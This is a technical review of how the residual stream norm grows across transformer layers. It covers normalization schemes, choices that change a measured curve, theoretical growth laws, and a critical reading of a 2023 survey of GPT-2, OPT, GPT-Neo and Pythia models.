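# Exponential growth of the residual stream norm across transformer layers: what has been measured

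## The residual stream and how its norm is measured

In GPT2-XL, the largest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 language models, the vector that carries a token's information through the network grows about 4.5% longer with each layer. A constant percentage increase per layer is exponential growth. How far this description holds depends on whether an exponential fits the measured curve better than slower growth laws do, and whether newer models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma grow in the same way. It also depends on how the rate varies with model size and over training, and on what happens at the first and last layers, where the curve bends. The mechanism also needs explaining, because these networks are designed so that the components that lengthen the vector receive no information about its length.

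A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, it looks up a vector of D numbers, called the embedding. D is the width of the model, which is 1,600 in GPT2-XL. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT2-XL, and each layer computes a new vector of the same width and adds it to the incoming one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

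Each layer contains two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from the residual streams of earlier positions. The MLP, or feed-forward, sublayer works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The vector that a sublayer adds to the stream is called its update. Elhage and colleagues point out that what one layer writes to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, expect the stream to lengthen with depth for this reason, although an update that points against the stream can shorten it.

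### Pre-norm, LayerNorm and RMSNorm

GPT-2 and most later language models use the pre-norm design, often written Pre-LN. Before a sublayer reads the stream, a normalization step rescales a copy of it to a fixed size. The sublayer works on the copy and adds its output to the original:

x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(Norm(x_l))

Here x_l is the residual stream at one position and f_l is a sublayer. A layer consists of two such steps. The attention sublayer takes Norm(x) as input and adds its update a, then the MLP sublayer takes Norm(x + a) as input and adds its update m. The layer's total update is a + m, which equals the stream after the layer minus the stream before it. The original 2017 transformer instead normalized the sum after each addition (post-norm), which reset the stream's length at every step, so growth could not accumulate across layers.

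Two kinds of normalization are in common use. LayerNorm computes the mean μ of the vector's D entries and their standard deviation σ, and turns each entry x_i into

y_i = γ_i (x_i − μ) / σ + β_i

where the gains γ_i and biases β_i are numbers that the model learns in training. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the bias:

y_i = γ_i x_i / r, with r = √((x_1² + … + x_D²) / D)

(Both formulas omit a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) RMSNorm has largely replaced LayerNorm in newer models, according to Csordás and colleagues. Lecture slides from IIT Delhi give the usual reasons: RMSNorm takes fewer operations and stores fewer parameters, and practitioners who had adopted pre-norm came to think that controlling scale mattered more than centering. If a vector's entries already average zero, the two operations differ only in the bias.

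Before the gains and biases are applied, either operation produces a vector of length √D (40 in GPT2-XL), whatever the length of its input. Doubling the residual stream therefore does not change the next sublayer's input, which depends only on the stream's direction. If updates still grow along with the stream, the cause must be the weights of the later layers or some property of the direction.

The model also normalizes the stream after the last layer, before computing its output scores, so the stream's overall length does not directly affect the prediction. The length does affect how much an update can change the stream's direction. An update of length 10 has a relative update size of 0.1 when added to a stream of length 100, enough to turn the stream noticeably, but only 0.02 when the stream has length 500. As the stream grows, later layers must therefore write larger vectors than early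 ones to have the same influence on its direction.

### Norm, standard deviation and variance

The length in question is the Euclidean or L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

‖x‖ = √(x_1² + … + x_D²)

The L2 norm suits the residual stream because rotation leaves the norm unchanged. Elhage and colleagues observe that the stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave as before. They set normalization aside, although LayerNorm does single out one direction, the one in which all entries are equal. A rotation would change the largest single entry, which researchers also sometimes plot, so a curve of maximum values need not have the same shape as a curve of norms.

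Some authors report the standard deviation of the entries instead, and some report the variance. For a vector whose entries average zero, the three quantities carry the same information:

Var = ‖x‖² / D and Std = ‖x‖ / √D

In GPT2-XL, a zero-mean stream with a norm of 200 has a standard deviation of 5 and a variance of 25. Using the standard deviation instead of the norm lowers the whole curve by a fixed factor but does not change its growth rate. The variance grows faster, by a factor of g² when the norm grows by a factor of g. Growth of 4.5% per layer in the norm is therefore growth of 9.2% per layer in the variance, and the slope on a logarithmic plot doubles. Two papers with consistent results can report rates that differ by about a factor of two if one uses the norm and the other uses the variance.

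If the mean μ is not zero, the relation becomes ‖x‖² = D(Std² + μ²). The standard deviation then doesn't determine the norm by itself, and can grow at a different rate from the norm. For example, if D = 1,600 and μ stays at 0.5 while the standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2, the norm grows from 44.7 to 82.5, a factor of 1.84.

### Growth factor and log growth

The growth factor of a layer is the norm after it divided by the norm before it:

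g_l = ‖x_{l+1}‖ / ‖x_l‖

where l now counts whole layers. Its natural logarithm, α_l = ln g_l, is the log growth. Growth factors multiply from layer to layer, while log growths add, which makes α the easier quantity to average and test. Growth is exponential when α is the same at every layer, and the plot of log norm against layer number is then a straight line.

For GPT2-XL, the growth factor of 1.045 per layer applies from layer 5 to layer 41. At that rate, the norm doubles about every 16 layers (ln 2 / ln 1.045 ≈ 15.7). Over the full 36 layers, the norm grows by a factor of about 4.9 (1.045³⁶) and the variance by a factor of about 24. Because the growth compounds, small differences in the per-layer factor have a large effect on the total. A factor of 1.04 would give a 4.1-fold increase in the norm over the same layers, and 1.05 would give a 5.8-fold increase.

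Evidence for exponential growth has to come from individual layers, because an average growth factor does not show the shape of the curve. The mean log growth per layer is the logarithm of the last norm minus the logarithm of the first, divided by the number of layers, so the norms in between cancel. For example, a norm that rises linearly by a factor of 4.9 over 36 layers has the same average growth factor, 1.045 per layer, as one that rises exponentially by the same total. But in the linear case, the growth factor falls from about 1.11 at the first layer to about 1.02 at the last.

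### Choices that change a measured curve

To measure the norm, a researcher runs text through the model and computes one number per layer. This requires several decisions, which papers do not always report.

The norm can be measured as the stream enters a layer, between the attention and MLP sublayers, or as the stream leaves the layer. A model with 48 layers has 49 measurement points at layer boundaries, counting the embedding, and "layer 5" may mean the stream before or after that layer's update. Being off by one layer is harmless in the middle of the network but matters more near the ends, where the growth factor changes quickly. Measuring after every sublayer gives twice as many points, so a growth factor of 1.045 per layer becomes an average of about 1.022 per step. Measuring the normalized copy that a sublayer receives would be a mistake, because normalization removes the information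 about the stream's norm. The last point of the curve has the same problem when software returns the last layer's output only after the final normalization.

The measured norm also depends on which tokens are included, because each position has its own residual stream and so its own curve. The first position often has a far larger norm than the rest, and researchers may have such a token in their data without having typed it. For example, the older loader in TransformerLens, an open-source library for recording and editing the internal vectors of language models, puts a beginning-of-sequence token before the text by default. According to a comment in the loader's source code, which appears in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, attention heads often use the first position as a resting place, even in models trained without the token. Padding tokens, which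 fill up short texts in a batch, can also follow their own curves. The GPT2-XL figure of 1.045 leaves out the first position.

The choice of text is also part of the measurement. Csordás and colleagues computed most of their results on ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math questions, so their sample has many tokens but only one kind of text.

How one averages over tokens can matter as much as which tokens one keeps. For example, a text might have ten tokens, nine with residual streams of norm 100 and the first with norm 3,000. If the nine norms double over some layers while the first stays the same, the mean norm grows from 390 to 480, a factor of 1.23. Averaging the logarithms of the norms instead gives a growth factor of 1.87, and dropping the first token gives 2. The growth factor of the mean norm is an average of the tokens' growth factors weighted by their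 starting norms, whereas the mean of the log norms weights every token equally. The two methods nearly agree when all tokens have similar norms, but a few very large norms are enough to make them differ, so the log version is the safer default for measuring growth rates.

Researchers may make the last choice without knowing it. Some software rewrites a model's weights on loading to make them easier to interpret, without changing the model's predictions. The older TransformerLens loader did this by default, and two of its steps matter for work on residual norms.

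Folding the LayerNorm gains into the weights that follow doesn't change the residual stream norm at any layer. Multiplying each entry by its gain and then applying a matrix gives the same result as applying a suitably rescaled matrix, so the gains can move into the matrix, leaving a pure normalization behind. This happens where each sublayer reads from the stream, and the updates it adds to the stream stay the same. Folding does change the norms of the weight matrices, which can mislead anyone comparing the growth of the stream with the growth of the weights.

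The other step, centering the writing weights, does change the norm. It subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the stream, which are the token and position embeddings and the output matrices of both sublayers. The stream's entries then average zero, and its squared norm falls by Dμ², where μ is their original mean. The predictions of a LayerNorm model don't change, because LayerNorm would have subtracted that mean anyway. The centered norm is √D times the standard deviation of the original stream, so a norm from centered weights and a standard deviation from raw weights give the same curve up to that constant factor. The GPT2-XL measurements used centered weights.

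The default has since changed. Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* on April 17 that the library's new loader keeps the raw weights unless the user asks for processing. The older loader still works, but a researcher who switches an old GPT-2 script to the new loader and changes nothing else will measure the uncentered stream, and the norms will differ wherever the mean is not zero. The TransformerLens migration guide gives the extra command that restores the earlier behavior.

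TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the processed weights for "residual-stream norm analysis", on the grounds that centering gives the stream a meaningful zero. This is good advice for GPT-2 and other LayerNorm models, where the mean of the stream doesn't affect anything the model computes. It doesn't apply to RMSNorm models, such as the Llama family, because RMSNorm keeps the mean. The sublayers read the component that centering would delete, so the norm should include it. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* has a related warning that folding can also center the reading weights, and that users should turn this centering off for RMSNorm. For OLMo 2, a post-norm model, the older loader in TransformerLens switches off both the folding and the centering of the writing weights.

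Comparing GPT-2 with Llama therefore means comparing a centered norm (equivalently, a standard deviation) with a raw norm. Each is the natural quantity for its architecture because the normalization step divides by it, up to a factor of √D.

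## Theory: which growth laws a pre-norm transformer allows

Normalization removes the stream's length from every sublayer's input, so the growth of the norm depends on the size of each update and its angle to the stream.

### How an update changes the norm

Let f be a layer's total update, a + m. The squared norm of a vector is its dot product with itself, so

‖x + f‖² = ‖x‖² + 2⟨x, f⟩ + ‖f‖²

The dot product ⟨x, f⟩ equals ‖x‖ ‖f‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the stream and the update. It is positive when the update points partly along the stream, zero at a right angle, and negative when the update points partly against the stream. Dividing by ‖x‖² and writing r for the relative update size ‖f‖ / ‖x‖ gives the growth factor:

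g² = 1 + 2r cos θ + r²

Suppose every layer adds an update of the same size u at a right angle to the stream. The middle term vanishes and the squared norm rises by u² per layer, so the norm eventually grows like √l. If updates of the same size all point along the stream, the norm rises by u per layer, which is linear growth. Any fixed positive cosine also eventually gives linear growth, with slope u cos θ, because the middle term outgrows u² as the norm increases. Exponential growth requires updates that grow as fast as the stream, and if r and θ are the same at every layer, so is g.

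| Size of each update | Angle to the stream | Norm after l layers | Growth factor at layer l |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant, u | right angle | √(‖x_0‖² + l u²) | falls toward 1, roughly 1 + 1/(2l) |
| constant, u | aligned | ‖x_0‖ + l u | falls toward 1, roughly 1 + 1/l |
| constant fraction r of the stream | any fixed angle | ‖x_0‖ g^l | constant |

These laws differ a great deal over the depth of a real model. The growth factor per layer falls with depth under both a linear and a square-root law. It reaches 1.045 at about layer 22 for a linear curve that starts near zero, and at about layer 11 for a square-root curve.

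The growth factor g depends on the angle between the update and the stream as well as on the update's length. To produce g = 1.045, an aligned update must be 4.5% as long as the stream, while one at a right angle must be about 30% as long (√(1.045² − 1) ≈ 0.303). The required length is 8.5% at a cosine of 0.5 and 22% at a cosine of 0.1. A 4.5% update at a right angle would lengthen the stream by only 0.1%. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, two unrelated random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.025, so an update unrelated to the stream is effectively orthogonal to it.

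There is also a minimum update size that holds whatever the angles are. The norm of a sum is never larger than the sum of the norms (the triangle inequality), so ‖x + a + m‖ ≤ ‖x‖ + ‖a‖ + ‖m‖. Dividing by ‖x‖ gives

g − 1 ≤ (‖a‖ + ‖m‖) / ‖x‖

At g = 1.045, the norms of the attention and MLP updates must therefore add up to at least 4.5% of the norm of the stream entering the layer. This minimum is enough only if both updates point in exactly the same direction as the stream. If x, a and m are all at right angles and the two updates are equally long, each must be about 21% as long as the stream. Between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, the stream's norm grows almost fivefold, so the minimum does too in absolute terms. One type of sublayer could supply all of the growth, but if the other type's updates stayed the same size, they would become smaller and smaller relative to the stream.

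### Bounded updates and the linear ceiling

Without normalization, updates could grow in proportion to the residual stream. For example, a linear sublayer that takes x directly as input doubles its output when x doubles. A pre-norm sublayer gives the same output for x and 2x, because normalization maps both to the same input.

Normalization also puts a ceiling on the size of an update. The output of LayerNorm always lies on an ellipsoid whose shape and position depend only on the learned gains and biases, as Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, state in a lemma. A sublayer is a continuous function of such outputs, so for given weights its update cannot exceed some maximum length B. Attention reads other positions as well, but it takes weighted averages of bounded vectors, so its updates are bounded too. If the weights have the same scale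 in every layer, one value of B serves for all of them, and

‖x_l‖ ≤ ‖x_0‖ + 2lB

Growth is then at most linear. The lower limit on the updates also implies this, because it means g − 1 is at most 2B / ‖x‖. A growth factor of 1.045 can therefore last only until the norm reaches about 44 times B.

Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives*, put this reasoning into a general form. They describe a residual block by a growth exponent q, which limits how fast the update can grow with the stream:

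‖f(x)‖ ≤ C‖x‖^q + b

The exponent q determines how fast the ceiling on the norm grows with the number of layers. The ceiling is polynomial for q below 1 (quadratic for q = 1/2, for example), exponential for q = 1, and doubly exponential for q above 1. Pre-norm can achieve q = 0 because the input to each sublayer has a fixed size. The ceiling of Gu and colleagues is then linear, rising by C + b per update. They obtain the same exponent when a bounded function such as tanh replaces the normalization, so a bounded input is enough to give a linear ceiling.

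The constants C and b must hold for every setting of the weights that the analysis permits. If a trained model's last layers have much larger weights than its first, the last layers set the slope, and the actual norm can lie far below the line in the early and middle layers. An exponent of q = 0 therefore rules out exponential growth that continues indefinitely as layers with weights of limited size are added, but it still allows an exponential stretch within a 48-layer model.

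Such a stretch can arise if later layers have larger weights or gains, so that B rises with depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that standard language models learn gains whose magnitude and direction vary from layer to layer, so the assumption of equal scale need not hold. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) also suggests that the gains may be responsible, because regularization, the penalty on large weights during training, restrains the weight matrices. Even with weights of equal scale, updates can grow for a while if the early ones are far below B and the stream's changing direction brings later ones closer to it.

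The stream norm can grow exponentially even if the updates stay the same size, as long as they gradually turn toward the stream. Suppose the updates start at a right angle to the stream, with 0.30 times its norm, and keep the same absolute size. The norm will grow by a factor of 1.045 per layer for 36 layers if the cosine of the angle between update and stream rises from 0 to about 0.68. A straight line on a logarithmic plot of the norm is not enough to show that the updates grow exponentially, so researchers must also measure the updates' sizes and angles.

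Training might favor updates that grow with the stream because each layer needs some influence on the stream's direction. *Learning in Compact Spaces* considers independent random updates of norm 1, which give a stream of norm √L after L layers. To be able to overwrite the stream, the next layer would need an update of about the same norm. If every layer wrote an update as long as the stream and at a right angle to it, the norm would grow by a factor of √2 per layer, or more than 260,000 over 36 layers. The norm in GPT2-XL grows far more slowly, at a rate consistent with each layer turning the stream by a smaller angle. An orthogonal update with r = 0.30 turns the stream by about 17 degrees, and if every layer does this, the norm grows by 4.5% per layer. This gives a possible reason for exponential growth but not a mechanism, since it doesn't explain how the weights produce the larger updates.

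### Growth at initialization

Before training, the conditions for square-root growth hold almost exactly. The weights are random, with the same distribution in every layer, and every sublayer receives an input of the same size, so each sublayer's output has the same expected norm, as Csordás and colleagues point out. The random weights also give the update no preferred direction relative to the stream, so the middle term of the norm identity averages to zero. The squared norm and the variance therefore grow linearly with depth.

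Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, works this out for attention and MLP sublayers together. If the stream's entries have variance v, an MLP sublayer raises it to

v + s²/2

where s² depends on the variances of the initial weights. The factor of one half comes from ReLU, the nonlinear function in this model, which sets negative values to zero. Attention starts out averaging almost uniformly over positions, so the parts of the streams that differ between positions largely cancel. Its contribution is therefore proportional to the cosine similarity between streams at different positions. This similarity settles to a limit in deep networks, after which each attention-MLP pair adds a constant amount of variance. By then the norm's growth factor is close to 1 + 1/(2l) after l layers, or about 1.012 at layer 40.

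The derivation assumes very wide networks, inputs in which all positions are statistically alike, and bidirectional attention, whereas GPT-style models attend only to earlier positions. Alekseev tested it on vision transformers by comparing predicted and measured gradient amplification, the factor by which training signals grow as they pass back through the layers. On real images and in a network of 128 attention-MLP pairs, the predictions for the middle and deep layers were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured values. Because the predicted amplification depends on the variance at every layer, this agreement also indirectly supports the variance formula.

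*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also derives linear growth of the forward variance for pre-norm transformers. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compares trained language models with randomly initialized versions. In the untrained models, the steps from one layer to the next had nearly equal lengths, as the theory predicts. Any exponential growth in a trained model must therefore have developed during training.

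### Three derivations of exponential growth

Kan and colleagues derive their result from control theory. They treat the layers as successive moments in time and training as the search for updates that steer the stream to a final state with low loss. Without a penalty on large weights, they show, the best solution for a pre-norm model can have arbitrarily large updates. Weight decay, the usual penalty, makes the problem well-defined, and they then obtain a bound on the mean absolute value of the entries after L layers:

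mean |X_L| ≤ (1 + C)^L ‖X_0‖ / √(nD)

Here X_0 contains the embeddings of all n tokens, ‖X_0‖ is the square root of the sum of all their squared entries, and C depends on the strength of the weight decay.

The right-hand side grows exponentially with L, but it is only an upper bound, so the theorem allows exponential growth without implying it. A norm that grew linearly, or not at all, would also satisfy the bound. With C = 0.1, for instance, the bound rises 31-fold over 36 layers, while a norm that grows by 10% of its initial value at each layer rises only 4.6-fold and never exceeds the bound.

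Kan and colleagues contrast this bound with one for Peri-LN, a design that normalizes each sublayer's output as well as its input. They prove that in Peri-LN the mean absolute value grows at most linearly and the variance at most quadratically. The contrast overstates the difference in growth laws, because a linear bound also holds for any pre-norm model with fixed weights. Gu and colleagues assign pre-norm an exponent of q = 0 for this reason. The practical difference is in the slope of the bound. In Peri-LN, the gains and biases of the output normalization limit each update directly, while in pre-norm the limit depends on all of the sublayer's weights.

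Aubry and colleagues start from measurements in more than 30 trained models. They computed each layer's Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the layer's update responds to a small change in the stream. The Jacobians of different layers turned out to share their leading singular vectors, the directions that a matrix stretches most. To connect this "coupling" with norm growth, Aubry and colleagues replace each layer by a linear map:

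x → (I + J)x

Suppose J is the same in every layer and the initial stream is an eigenvector of J, meaning that J only rescales it by a factor s. Then each layer multiplies the norm by 1 + s. The log growth is the same in every layer, so the expodistance, which measures how much log growth varies across layers, is zero.

The weak step is the replacement of the update f(x) by Jx. A Jacobian describes changes in the update: f(x + δ) is approximately f(x) + Jδ for a small δ. For f(x) to equal Jx, the update would have to double when the stream doubles, as in a linear layer. A normalized sublayer behaves differently, because f(tx) = f(x) for every positive t. Differentiating both sides with respect to t, at t = 1, gives

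Jx = 0

The linear map then leaves x unchanged and predicts no growth, even though the real update may be large. This objection follows from the layer's formula, not from measurements of Jx in trained models.

For a single sublayer, the result is exact apart from the tiny constant in the normalization. It is equally exact for a whole layer in models whose attention and MLP sublayers take the same normalized stream as input in parallel. It is approximate in the more common sequential layer, because the MLP's input is Norm(x + a), and rescaling x without rescaling a changes the direction of the sum. If J_m is the MLP's own Jacobian, then J_m(x + a) = 0, and Jx = −J_m a for the whole layer. This is small when the attention update is short compared with the stream, but it may not be small in the first layers.

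A matrix that maps x to f(x) always exists, but it need not be the Jacobian, whose coupling Aubry and colleagues measured. Their other measurements also fit the derivation poorly. The derivation requires the leading singular values to stay constant over depth, but these showed no consistent pattern across the trained models. The derivation also predicts that the stream moves in a straight line, since an eigenvector keeps its direction.

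To test straightness, Aubry and colleagues rescale every step to length 1 and divide the number of steps by the distance from start to finish. A straight path has a score of 1, and a path of 32 steps at right angles to each other has a score of √32, or about 5.7. Trained models averaged 4.25 and untrained ones 6.54. In a model with 32 layers, a score of 4.25 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.025 between pairs of updates. This conversion is rough because the models have between 12 and 80 layers, but by this estimate the trained models' updates are much closer to orthogonal than to aligned. Trained models may have both the coupling and the exponential growth, but this derivation does not show that one explains the other.

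Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, offer a shorter argument in a study of why safety-trained models refuse harmless requests. They attribute exponential growth to the additive update rule and state the norm identity correctly. Then they assume that the update is approximately aligned with the stream, and conclude that

‖x + f‖ ≈ ‖x‖ √(1 + ‖f‖² / ‖x‖²)

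When an update f is orthogonal to the stream x, the term 2⟨x, f⟩ is zero and the new norm is √(‖x‖² + ‖f‖²). When the update is aligned with the stream, the new norm is ‖x‖ + ‖f‖. An update 4.5% as long as the stream therefore increases the norm by 0.1% if it is orthogonal and by 4.5% if it is aligned.

The argument would still be incomplete if the formula were corrected. Both versions of the formula give exponential growth only if ‖f‖ / ‖x‖ stays constant from layer to layer, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why it should. The additive rule alone allows all three growth laws.

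### Claims of exponential variance and O(L) growth

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the best-known claim of exponential growth in pre-norm models. It states that the output variance "exponentially grows with the model depth", and that the derivative of a deep layer therefore approaches the identity matrix. A layer like this passes its input through almost unchanged and contributes little to training.

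The version of the gradient theorem in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) assumes that the inputs, intermediate vectors and weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, and also assumes that the variance grows exponentially. With weights of the same scale in every layer, the Gaussian assumptions alone would give linear growth, as they do at initialization. Because the theorem assumes exponential growth, it can't serve as evidence that the growth occurs.

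The condition also gives reason to doubt the conclusion about deep layers. In Alekseev's model, an MLP sublayer multiplies both the variance and the mean squared gradient by 1 + s²/(2v). If s stays fixed while v grows, this factor approaches 1 and the layer approaches the identity, but the variance then grows only linearly. If later MLPs have larger weights, so that the variance grows by 9.2% per layer, the mean squared gradient also grows by 9.2% per layer, and the layers do not approach the identity. Trained weights are not independent random numbers, so this does not refute the claim for real models, but it shows that exponential growth from larger weights need not make deep layers ineffective.

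*Attention Residuals* (Chen et al., 2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team, replaces the plain sum of layer outputs with a learned weighted combination and describes the resulting output magnitudes as more uniform across depth. Flecto's web summary of the report gives a different growth law for standard residual connections, under which hidden states "grow as O(L) with depth", where L is the number of layers. Strictly, O(L) is also an upper bound, so growth is at most linear. This matches the upper bound for bounded updates with weights of equal scale. Typical growth would be linear only if updates had constant size and some steady alignment with the stream, because orthogonal updates of constant size give only √L growth.

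The O(L) claim and the exponential claim may describe different quantities, because "depth" can mean either a layer's position within one model or the total number of layers in each of a series of models, and the two can follow different growth laws. Suppose the norm in an L-layer model grows by a factor of 1 + k/L at each layer, with the same k for every model. The norm then grows exactly exponentially within each model, but the final norm approaches e^k times the initial norm as L increases, so it hardly depends on the number of layers. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* compares the last-layer variance of models with different depths, which does not show how the variance grows from layer to layer within any one of them.

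## The 2023 survey of GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia models

Theory does not determine how the norm grows in a trained pre-norm model, so the case for exponential growth depends on measurements. The figure of 1.045 comes from a survey that two interpretability researchers published online in May 2023. They had noticed the growth independently, one as a rising standard deviation in the 12-layer GPT-2 small and the other as a rising norm in GPT2-XL. They measured both models again, along with distilgpt2 (a compressed version of GPT-2 small), Meta's OPT models, and the GPT-Neo and Pythia models from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The new measurements reproduced both earlier results after the researchers converted the standard deviations in GPT-2 small to norms, using the model's width of 768.

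### Prompts and positions

The researchers had GPT-4 write dozens of strings that could plausibly have appeared in GPT-2's training data, and added a few of their own. They ran these strings through GPT2-XL and recorded the norm at every layer and every position except position 0, which holds an end-of-text marker. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* confirms that in GPT-2 models the norm at position 0 rises sharply in certain layers and falls back near the end of the network. The researchers also published their code as a notebook.

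A few dozen strings are enough to show the broad shape of a curve, because the norm is measured for every token at every layer. They are weak evidence for a precise growth rate, because tokens in the same string share a context and so aren't independent observations. One language model wrote the strings in imitation of web pages, and they are probably more uniform than real web pages. The survey also doesn't compare different kinds of text, such as prose and code, so it can't show whether the growth rate depends on the input.

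### The GPT2-XL curve

Across all layers of GPT2-XL, the norm rises from about 30 to more than 200. Between layers 5 and 41, it grows by an average factor of 1.045 per layer. The researchers plotted this growth in several ways, some of which distinguish exponential from slower growth much better than others.

One plot shows the norm of each token in a short prompt, "MATS is really cool". On a logarithmic axis, every token after the end-of-text marker has a nearly straight line, so the exponential shape in GPT2-XL isn't just a product of averaging over tokens. An average can have a different shape from the curves that go into it. If two tokens start with the same norm, and one grows by 3% per layer and the other by 6%, their mean norm grows by 4.5% per layer at first but by 5.2% after 36 layers, because the faster token gradually dominates. The mean therefore bends upward on a logarithmic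 axis even though both tokens grow exponentially. Averaging can also hide a bend in individual curves. A single prompt can't show how much the growth rate varies from token to token.

A second plot shows each token's growth factor directly. For ordinary tokens, the factor drops quickly from a high initial value and then stays slightly above 1. The researchers describe it as approximately constant and conclude that the growth is exponential. The plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because its vertical axis also has to fit the first position's growth factor, which starts out huge. If the growth were linear, the factor would keep falling, but the decline would be easy to miss at that scale.

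The most informative plot, in an appendix, shows the stream's standard deviation at layer N divided by 1.045^N, so exponential growth of exactly 4.5% per layer appears as a horizontal line. The curve rises sharply over the first layers, where growth is faster than that, and then stays flat.

The flat stretch is evidence against linear and square-root laws, because over this much growth either would show up as a hump after the division. A linear curve that matched the exponential at layers 5 and 41 would lie above it in between, by as much as 35% at around layer 18. A square-root curve matched at the same two layers would be up to 74% too high, at around layer 15.

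This comparison is still made by eye. The survey contains no goodness-of-fit statistic, no error bar on the factor of 1.045, and no linear or square-root fit to the same points. A curve whose growth factor drifted from 1.05 to 1.04, for example, would look almost the same as an exponential.

The researchers don't give a rule for starting at layer 5 and stopping at layer 41. If they chose this range because the curve looks straight there on a log scale, the straightness is partly a result of the choice. This is less worrying than it would be in a shorter model, because the range includes 36 of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, and it would be hard to find such a long straight stretch by selection alone if the norm really grew linearly. The choice of range also affects the growth rate. The 1.045 figure is an average over these layers, and starting earlier would raise it by including the fast growth of the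 first layers.

### Smaller GPT-2 models and other families

The residual stream grows much faster per layer in GPT-2 small than in GPT2-XL. Its mean standard deviation in GPT-2 small rises from about 2 after layer 0 to nearly 16 after layer 11, which corresponds to norms of roughly 55 and 440. This eightfold increase over 11 steps averages a factor of about 1.21 per layer. GPT2-XL grows 4.9-fold over 36 layers, a factor of 1.045 per layer. The growth rate therefore differs between models that share a design and a training set.

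Growth in distilgpt2 and GPT-2 small also has a different shape. The researchers describe it as superexponential, meaning that the growth factor itself increases with depth and the curve bends upward on a logarithmic plot. An exponential curve from 2 to 16 would pass through about 5.7 halfway. A superexponential curve with the same endpoints passes below that point, whereas linear and square-root curves pass above it.

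The difference between GPT-2 small and GPT2-XL may have less to do with size than it seems. The range from layer 5 to layer 41 leaves out the first five layers of GPT2-XL and the last seven. The same cut would remove all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, so the survey is comparing the middle of GPT2-XL with the whole of GPT-2 small. The upward bend could be typical of small models, or it could come from the final layers, which make up a larger share of a short network. The survey lacks the measurements to distinguish these explanations.

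For most of the other models, the researchers report exponential growth over extended stretches of layers, which appear as straight lines on their logarithmic plots. They give a growth factor and a range of layers only for GPT2-XL, so the evidence for the rest is how straight the lines look. A straight line is weaker evidence of exponential growth when the norm rises less along it. If the norm only doubles, a linear curve with the same endpoints differs from an exponential by at most about 6%, compared with 35% for the nearly fivefold rise in GPT2-XL. Nobody could reliably see a 6% difference on a logarithmic plot of a dozen models.

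The growth is probably not peculiar to GPT-2, since the norm rises over much of the depth in all of the surveyed families. Three organizations trained these models on different data. They also used different amounts of weight decay, which the researchers give as 0.1 for OPT and GPT-Neo and 0.01 for Pythia. Because the families differ in several ways at once, the comparison can't show how any one difference affects the growth rate.

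All four families are pre-norm designs with LayerNorm, so the survey's results may not hold for models with RMSNorm, such as Llama and Qwen. A later survey, *The residual growth landscape*, covers 43 models from 15 architecture families, but it measures growth as the ratio of the last layer's norm to the first layer's. This ratio doesn't show the shape of the curve between those layers, which is where the 2023 survey is most useful.

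### Falling norms in EleutherAI models

In some of the EleutherAI models, the norm falls in the later layers. The survey doesn't discuss the models individually, but a reader commented that all the decreases occur in the last two layers. The norm in these models could therefore still grow exponentially over a long run of earlier layers, but not through the whole network.

The researchers had expected the norm always to grow. They reasoned that a sublayer receives only a normalized copy of the stream, which makes it hard to remove what an earlier layer wrote. To delete a vector v, a later sublayer must add exactly −v, but normalization has rescaled the v in its input.

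Suppose the streams of two tokens point in the same direction, with norms 100 and 150, and an unwanted component makes up 60% of each stream's length. The component then has length 60 in the first stream and 90 in the second. Normalization makes the two streams identical, so an MLP sublayer must write the same update to both. If it writes a vector of length 75 pointing opposite to the component, it overshoots by 15 in the first stream and leaves 15 of the component in the second.

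The researchers suggest, without testing it, that the norm falls because a model can sometimes predict the LayerNorm scale, the number by which normalization divides the stream. If all tokens had nearly the same norm at some layer, the weights could contain the right length for the deletion, and the errors in the example would almost disappear. A model could also estimate the scale from the stream's direction, if streams that point in certain directions tended to be longer. The sublayers could then cancel old content accurately enough to shorten the stream.

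The fall may need less explanation than they thought, because shortening the stream is much easier than deleting a particular vector from it. By the norm identity, the growth factor is below 1 whenever

cos θ < −r/2

where r is the relative update size and θ is the angle between update and stream. An update one-fifth as long as the stream shortens it once the cosine is below −0.1, an angle of about 96 degrees. Normalization doesn't hide the information that a sublayer needs for this, since it preserves the stream's direction (after centering). A sublayer that wrote a vector of length 20 directly against the stream would reduce a norm of 100 to 80 and a norm of 150 to 130, without any estimate of either. Normalization makes exact deletion difficult, but it gives no reason to expect that the norm can never fall.

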